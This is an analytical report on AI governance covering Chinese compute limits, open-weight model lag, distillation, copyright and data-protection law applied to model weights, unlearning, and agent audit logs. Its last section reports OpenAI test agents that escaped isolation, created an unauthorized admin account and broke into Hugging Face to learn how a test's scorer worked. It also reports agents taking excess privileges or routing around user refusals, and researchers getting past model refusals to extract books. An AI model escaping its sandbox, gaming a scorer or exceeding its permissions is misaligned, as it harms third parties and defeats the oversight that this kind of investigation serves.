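Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures that it holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, all in Huawei's Ascend chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028. The estimated total of smuggled chips is eight times Horinger's current capacity, which shows how much smuggling has mattered to China and how small its largest data centers are.

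Huawei probably can't make up the difference soon. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much as Huawei can use in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two leads gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

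Chinese developers' own plans are more direct evidence. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips, most of them abroad. If it loses all foreign computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then come out around the middle of 2027. The article, a Reuters story, also reports that Moonshot is trying to rent more chips in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center.

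Z.AI, also called Zhipu, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but it can't be the only cause of the delay, because Z.AI was already behind when the rule took effect.

The evidence so far comes from unnamed people describing what might happen, and the February deadline for existing data centers to get licenses has not passed. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) expect uneven effects. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers, while other developers mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but says the shift to domestic chips could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign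 restrictions. A government that gains a year's delay this way may therefore have less influence later.

### Stolen and published weights

There is much less public evidence about stolen weights than about smuggled chips. Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that hackers were targeting "proprietary AI models and source code", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Hackers who target a model may not get it, and a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. The best-known loss was a leak in 2023. Meta had shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but they appeared on a public forum within about a week, and Meta could not get the copies back.

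Developers who publish their weights choose to give up control over them. They can't withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Too many copies now exist for any government to collect. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and form the base of about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

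Chips still limit what a person can do with downloaded weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights. But the November rule lets a restricted company rent up to 757 H100s at one data center without a license.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If published weights can't be called back, the remaining protection is that the best open-weight models are not the best models. The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures the gap in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats models as pupils and tasks as questions, and fits an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task so that

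probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro's nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI reports that gap as the lag.

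CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same approach on a newer Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports separate tests of models' hacking skills. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the best open and closed models over several months.

| Evaluator (2026) | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed model it matched | Lag |
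|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
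| Epoch AI, June | The best since January | General ability | Several | 4 months on average |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with models only two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on, so its figure is more convincing. CAISI also reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap and that a US government body may have a political agenda. British testers found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

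A lag measured in months can understate the gap on the hardest tasks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the best American models. K3 averaged 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best models. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome of such a flaw, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

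The low cost of running some models makes access harder to control. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before others get similar abilities without safeguards. A few months is useful to a bank with a good security team but is very little time for a hospital running ten-year-old software.

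The right length for a lead over China is less clear for people who want it to make room for slowing down AI development. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind without changing the belief that China is catching up. If so, even a control that reliably adds six months to the lead may not produce the caution its supporters hope for.

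### Passing on abilities without the weights

Distillation can shorten the lag even if no chip or file crosses a border. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", over an ordinary connection, saves the good answers and trains its own model, the "student", on them. Training adjusts the student's weights until it tends to produce similar answers. The teacher's weights stay on its owner's servers.

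In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. If each example had 2,000 tokens and was used once, the training took about 9 × 10^18 operations. One H100 chip can perform that many in six or seven hours, so a limit on chips would not prevent training of this size.

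Distillation is limited, though, because the student model learns only what the examples demonstrate and first needs good general pretraining, which still takes a large training run. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also disputed DeepSeek's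 figure of $5.6 million for training a model, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but the US alleges that the companies got around restrictions on who may use the models and broke the terms of use.

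The two sides disagree more sharply about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The American agencies called it "the critical core" of these companies' model development. The House committee wrote that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture. In the Reuters investigation, one unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

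The quantities support the more modest view. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 200 billion tokens, while a large training run uses ten trillion or more. Distilled answers therefore can't have replaced pretraining. They could still matter a lot in the later stage of training, where a small number of good examples teaches a model to reason or write code. Chan makes the same distinction, and so expects anti-distillation measures to slow updates to existing models and chip limits to slow the next flagship models.

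Events this autumn offer a rough test. American developers got better at blocking distillation, and one person told Reuters that this had delayed GLM-5.5. Another said that Moonshot had also slowed down and had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If both accounts are right, distillation helped these companies considerably, and blocking it at two American developers made it harder but didn't end it. Later delays will be hard to interpret because either the blocking or the November chip rule could have caused them.

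### What Chinese developers changed in autumn 2026

Several Chinese developers have recently released less than they used to. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The experiments on filtering out dangerous biology suggested that keeping an ability out of a published model may protect it better than guardrails do. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from the training data balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect.

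Ding and Anderson link the changes with China's October draft export catalogue, which would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The timing fits, and a company unsure whether publishing counts as exporting would have good reason to publish a weaker model or none at all.

Money is a simpler explanation for Alibaba's behavior. A company that publishes its best model lets every cloud provider compete to sell it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that openness brought Chinese developers users around the world but cost them revenue, and the House committee concluded that a "monetization phase has begun". Money doesn't explain why Tencent and Moonshot would remove abilities that some customers would pay for.

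Safety concerns may explain that better. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. In November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models' hacking skills would soon be good enough to do real harm. At least some of the caution predates the draft catalogue. Z.AI reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August, two months before the catalogue appeared.

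Alibaba's next releases should help show why it kept the Qwen weights private. If it was unsure about export law, it would have reason to publish them once the ministries confirm that open releases need no license. If it wants the revenue, it will keep selling access whatever the final catalogue contains.

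## Whether data law reaches what a model has learned

Copyright and data protection law mostly apply to particular material, whereas a government can require a license to export a model's weights whatever they contain. A novelist can object to copies of her novel, and a patient to the use of her records. Both laws apply while a developer collects and prepares training data. After training, their reach depends largely on whether the weights still contain any of that material.

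Nobody can find out what a model has learned about a person by searching its weights file. If the developer trained the model on a patient's forum post about her migraines, the post may only slightly influence how the model writes about headaches. But if dozens of other pages quoted the post, the model may be able to repeat it word for word. Researchers call this memorization, and they test for it by trying to get the model to reproduce the text.

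### What researchers have recovered

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models released in 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered.

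| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 percent | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 percent | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 percent | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 percent | Yes |

GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low score may reflect better safeguards rather than less memorization. The results are also weak evidence about ordinary books, because the researchers mainly chose titles that an earlier experiment had found to be heavily memorized.

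Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. With open weights, researchers can calculate how likely a model is to produce any given text without having to get it to generate that text. They moved through each book in small steps, each time using 50 tokens as a prompt and calculating the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. For that probability to reach 50 percent, the model has to give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6 percent, which it could not do just by imitating the author's style.

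Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached that level for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first line, it could generate nearly the whole book. But it reached that level for only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta for training on their books.

Repetition probably explains much of this difference, since people have quoted Harry Potter all over the internet. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Carlini and colleagues reported the same year that larger models memorize more, and that a model with six billion parameters had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data. But Meta's first Llama model reached the 50 percent level for only 4.4 percent of the Harry Potter novel, despite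 having 65 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about a tenth as much text.

Large language models probably can't memorize most of their training text. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for Llama 3.1 70B, it can store about 250 billion bits, or about one sixtieth of a bit for each of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta trained it on. Even well-compressed English needs several bits per token, so the weights could hold less than 1 percent of the text.

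Image models also memorize little. In 2023 Carlini and another group of colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found about 100 near copies of the originals. Nearly all of the copied originals appeared in the training data at least 100 times.

A court has to ask whether a particular model contains a particular work, because asking whether it contains "the training data" can't get a useful answer.

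### Song lyrics in Munich

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The two sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it produced long, recognisable versions with some errors.

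OpenAI argued that no identifiable part of the model held the lyrics, and that the model generated a text only when a user prompted it. It also called nearly all the answers hallucinations (invented output), not reproductions. The court rejected both arguments. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a copy exists under German law if a work is fixed in physical form and others can perceive it, even indirectly, and even if training has broken it up into parameters. The judges thought the answers were too long and complex to be a coincidence, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

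The court held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining (automated analysis) covers copies made while assembling training data but not the copying that happens in training itself. It also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the answers because the questions were so simple. A user who deliberately provoked a model into reproducing a work might be responsible instead.

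The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the two models and in their answers, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to pay damages and disclose the related revenue. OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the ruling misunderstands how models work, because they learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that users can simply retrieve.

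German legal scholars disagree about the ruling too. Förster (2026) quotes Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). An MP3 file contains no sound and omits some of the original recording, but it is still considered a copy because a program can calculate a recognisable song from it. The comparison works well when a short request for "Mambo No. 5" produces "Mambo No. 5". It is weaker when researchers have to type in half a passage to get the other half, because they are supplying part of the work. Suno has said it will appeal, according to Mondaq's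 *GEMA v. Suno*.

### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court decided a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, had brought against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its original claim about training because the evidence indicated that Stability had trained the model on servers outside the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's limited records made it hard to work out what had happened where.

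That left Getty's argument about imports. English law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article that would have infringed copyright if someone had made it in the United Kingdom. Getty accepted that the weights didn't store its photographs, but argued that this was irrelevant because making the weights had involved copying the photographs.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object. She also treated downloads of the weights in the United Kingdom as imports, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and that these weights never had. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" they learned in training.

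CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* agrees with the result but doubts the word "never". The law firm thinks a model trained on a single picture would inevitably contain that picture, so it might be better to say the finished model is no longer a copy. The 2023 extraction experiment raises a similar doubt, because Stable Diffusion could reproduce about 100 of its training images. But Getty's concession gave the judge little reason to ask whether the model had memorized any particular photograph.

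The two courts reached opposite results largely because they had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA showed that the models could reproduce nine song lyrics, while Getty conceded that the weights stored none of its pictures. The courts also applied different rules, since GEMA relied on an author's basic right to control copying and Getty on a narrower ban on dealing in copies made elsewhere. The type of work probably mattered as well, because popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, while most of an agency's photographs appear on few. If Getty had shown that the weights could reproduce one of its photographs on request, the English judge might have treated the weights as a copy under her own test.

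The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ (High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the appeal hearing in November 2026.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle this question soon. In *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher complained about Google's chatbot Gemini. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, said on 3 November 2026 that the mining exception generally permits training if the developer had lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. This conflicts with the Munich court's narrower reading. But according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not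 to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The Munich appeal court could still refer its own case to the EU court.

If the Munich view prevails, it will affect firms that install models as well as those that develop them. The software firm that downloaded an open-weight model for the clinic's agent may be copying song lyrics each time it installs the model on another server, even if the agent only books appointments.

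### Whether the weights are personal data

The patient with the migraines would rely on the GDPR, but European regulators have taken opposite views on whether it would help her. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that language models don't store personal data. Software cuts text into tokens before training, and the weights record only how tokens relate to one another, so in the authority's view no part of the file refers to an identifiable person. It concluded that just storing a model isn't processing personal data. On this reading, the patient could assert her rights over what users type in and what the model answers, but not over the weights. Unlawful training by the developer also wouldn't make it unlawful for somebody else to use the model.

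The European Data Protection Board disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and also very unlikely that ordinary questions would bring such data out. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

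Under this test, before the software firm uses someone else's model, the Board also expects it to make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained that model unlawfully.

The Board's position fits the experiments better. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some of the texts they recovered appeared in only one training document. Hamburg's argument goes too far, because by the same reasoning the weights couldn't contain Harry Potter either. It is more persuasive for most people who appear once or twice in trillions of words and whose details nobody could extract. For them, the Board's test may well lead to the same result as Hamburg's argument.

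In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, in a package separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026. The Parliament and the Council have to agree before any of them takes effect. As the Commission proposed them, the changes would do three things that matter here:

- Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to let it identify the person, even if another organisation could.
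- Developers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object.
- Developers who found sensitive data, such as health data, in their training data or in a model would have to remove it. If that took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The last change assumes that a model can contain personal data, which is the Board's view but not Hamburg's. But it would let a developer leave the data in the weights and rely on a filter. That might be reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would do little for an open-weight model, since users can remove the filter. The first change could help the software firm argue that the weights aren't personal data in its hands. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to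 reject that change.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models because of how the companies built them, which avoids the question of what is inside the models. Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement finalized in 2021, it had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

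The agency has used the same remedy several times since. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms it had built with data its app had collected from children without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the facial images it had collected and the algorithms it had developed from them.

These orders are easier to apply than the Munich test because the FTC only has to show where the data went. They also remove the profit from breaking the law, which deleting the data alone would not. But the agency can act only against conduct that some law already forbids, such as deceiving customers. All three companies settled, so no court tested the remedy in those cases. Their models were also fairly small and specialised, which made them much cheaper to replace than a general-purpose model with a million business customers.

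A European regulator might have similar powers. According to the Data Protection Board's opinion, regulators may order a developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model if removing only the unlawful data isn't possible and the order is proportionate. The proportionality condition favours large developers, because a regulator would find it hard to justify destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros over a few thousand forum posts. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

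### Machine unlearning

Removing only the unlawful material from the model would be more proportionate. The Munich court's order seems to require something like this, since OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics inside the models as well as in their answers. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged developers can't easily remove data after training. It suggests filters, licenses or retraining, but a filter would affect only the answers. OpenAI told the court that a ban on copies in the model would force it to shut down its German service.

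The only certain way to remove the data's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that data. For a large model, this takes months of work and incurs the full cost of the chips again. A developer could instead split the training data into ten parts from the start and train a separate model on each, so that only one would need retraining later. But ten models each trained on a tenth of the data usually perform worse than one trained on all of it.

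Most research therefore looks for shortcuts. A developer might, for example, train the model briefly to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text so that its general ability doesn't suffer. Afterwards the model usually stops giving the unwanted answers. Tests of whether the information has gone are much less encouraging:

- Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo the best unlearning methods with 16 steps or fewer of further training.
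- Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and then asked about the others. If the information had really gone, relearning one fact shouldn't help with an unrelated one. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy.
- Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits each, which people often do to run a model on a cheaper computer. Models that had seemed to keep 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge now had 83 percent of it.

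The last result probably arises because the shortcuts change the weights only slightly, and rounding erases many of the changes. The Data Protection Board considers the means people are reasonably likely to use to extract personal data, and rounding weights is routine. A developer that publishes an unlearned model would therefore struggle to show that nobody could recover the data. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has a better case, because customers cannot round the weights or train them further.

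### What data law misses

**Downloaded weights.** A court order binds only the parties to the case. Stability told the English court that it had retired all the versions of Stable Diffusion in dispute, but anyone who had already downloaded them still has them. The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone it shared the data with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that lets anyone download its weights anonymously doesn't know whom to tell.

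**Distilled models.** Suppose a developer has to delete a model because it was trained on stolen medical records, but another company has already trained a smaller model on its answers. The FTC's approach could cover the smaller model if the developer had made it too, depending on the wording of the order. The order would not bind a different company, which may not know about the records. Under the Munich court's test, the smaller model would infringe a songwriter's copyright only if it could reproduce the song, and it could have learned a great deal from the first model without being able to do that.

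The facts needed to grow a dangerous virus aren't personal data, and copyright doesn't protect them. Advocate General Szpunar repeated in the Google case that publishers have rights only in the way an article is expressed, not in the "mere facts" it reports (Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). A scientific publisher could object to the copying of its articles, but it could also license them, and the model would be just as dangerous. Filtering such text out before training seems to work, as the experiments on biology showed, but neither copyright nor data protection law requires developers to do it, so lawmakers who want it done have to use safety law.

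People may be unable to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. GEMA had an unusually easy case, because OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on the lyrics and anyone could get them by asking ChatGPT. If a developer used an author's book but the model can't repeat its words, the author has no such evidence. Getty said after its defeat that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and asked governments for stronger transparency rules (BusinessCloud). Discussing the Google case in the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the council's director, Angela Mills Wade, points out that a lack of evidence that a developer used an article doesn't prove that it didn't.

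The patient is in a weaker position than either. She can ask the developer what data it holds about her, but the GDPR excuses an organisation that can show it cannot identify her in its files, unless she supplies details that let it do so. She would have to remember the post and send its text or web address. Even then, the developer could check only if it had kept the training data. A developer that deleted the data after training, perhaps to protect people's privacy, could truthfully answer that it has nothing to search.

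## Whether permissions and logs show who did what

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left far more evidence than most developers keep about their training data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on its own computers and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Instead they communicated with one another, got online and entered Hugging Face's systems. Both companies and an outside evaluator have published what they could reconstruct, so the incident is a good test of whether records can show what agents did.

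### What the records showed about the break-in

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, on 16 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. The disclosure describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out the order of the attack and the credentials involved. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but not which model the system ran on.

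Investigators identified who was responsible by comparing two sets of records. On 20 July, while following up an alert on its network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

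The logs were less useful for establishing motive. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, from which Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion because METR could also read the agents' reasoning.

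Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

With both sources, the researchers could trace most messages to the agent that wrote them. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and their reasoning was mostly about how to trick the program that scored the test. The agents seem to have entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's figures support part of this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model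 has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The transcripts were incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that posted each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. METR could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

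The researchers also couldn't read all the transcripts they had, since many ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. "It was very credulous," METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

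OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. That left out May, when the agents first messaged one another, and 19 July, when they broke into OpenAI's own computers. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Most of the warnings were in OpenAI's records before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to an administrator account that agents had created without permission. OpenAI took the affected service offline and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. According to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood the significance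 of the agents' messages. Better logs would not have helped much, because nobody with enough authority had put the existing ones together.

### What developers disclose about ordinary agents

Few outsiders will ever see records like those METR received. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, such as ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. They may have missed some safeguards, because they relied on published material, did not test the products and got substantive comments on only four.

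The index is most useful for showing how much of an agent's activity a customer can reconstruct afterwards. Ten of the 30 agents gave a detailed record of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only warned customers who reached a limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers could follow individual tasks. Four agents that run on their own had no documented way to be stopped.

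Websites often cannot tell that an agent is visiting. Only seven of the 30 agents published enough stable technical details for a website to verify them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so an online shop's log of their visits would look like the log of a person shopping. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check where they came from.

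### More access than the task needs

Permissions can narrow down who could have done something, but only if they are tightly limited. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 2.4 million people's accounts over 90 days and found that employees used 4 percent of the permissions they held. Oso sells software for managing permissions, so it benefits from an alarming figure, and some unused permissions are for emergencies. Still, an agent that inherits an employee's account also gets the unused permissions, and it may try things the employee never did.

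Agents also tend to use the extra access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents that could choose among tools with different levels of access, and found that they often chose a more powerful one than the task required. Further training reduced this without making the agents worse at their tasks.

A user's refusal doesn't always stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. This helps if the user objected to one file, but not if they objected to the whole idea. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public website, but an automatic check blocked it.

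### Approvals that nobody reads

An audit log can record that a person approved an action, but there is little good evidence that people consider actions before approving them. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users approve without thinking. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

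Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent on a coding task, and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent). The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Another AI model, used as an automatic reviewer, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to promote the reviewer, and the testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the requests.

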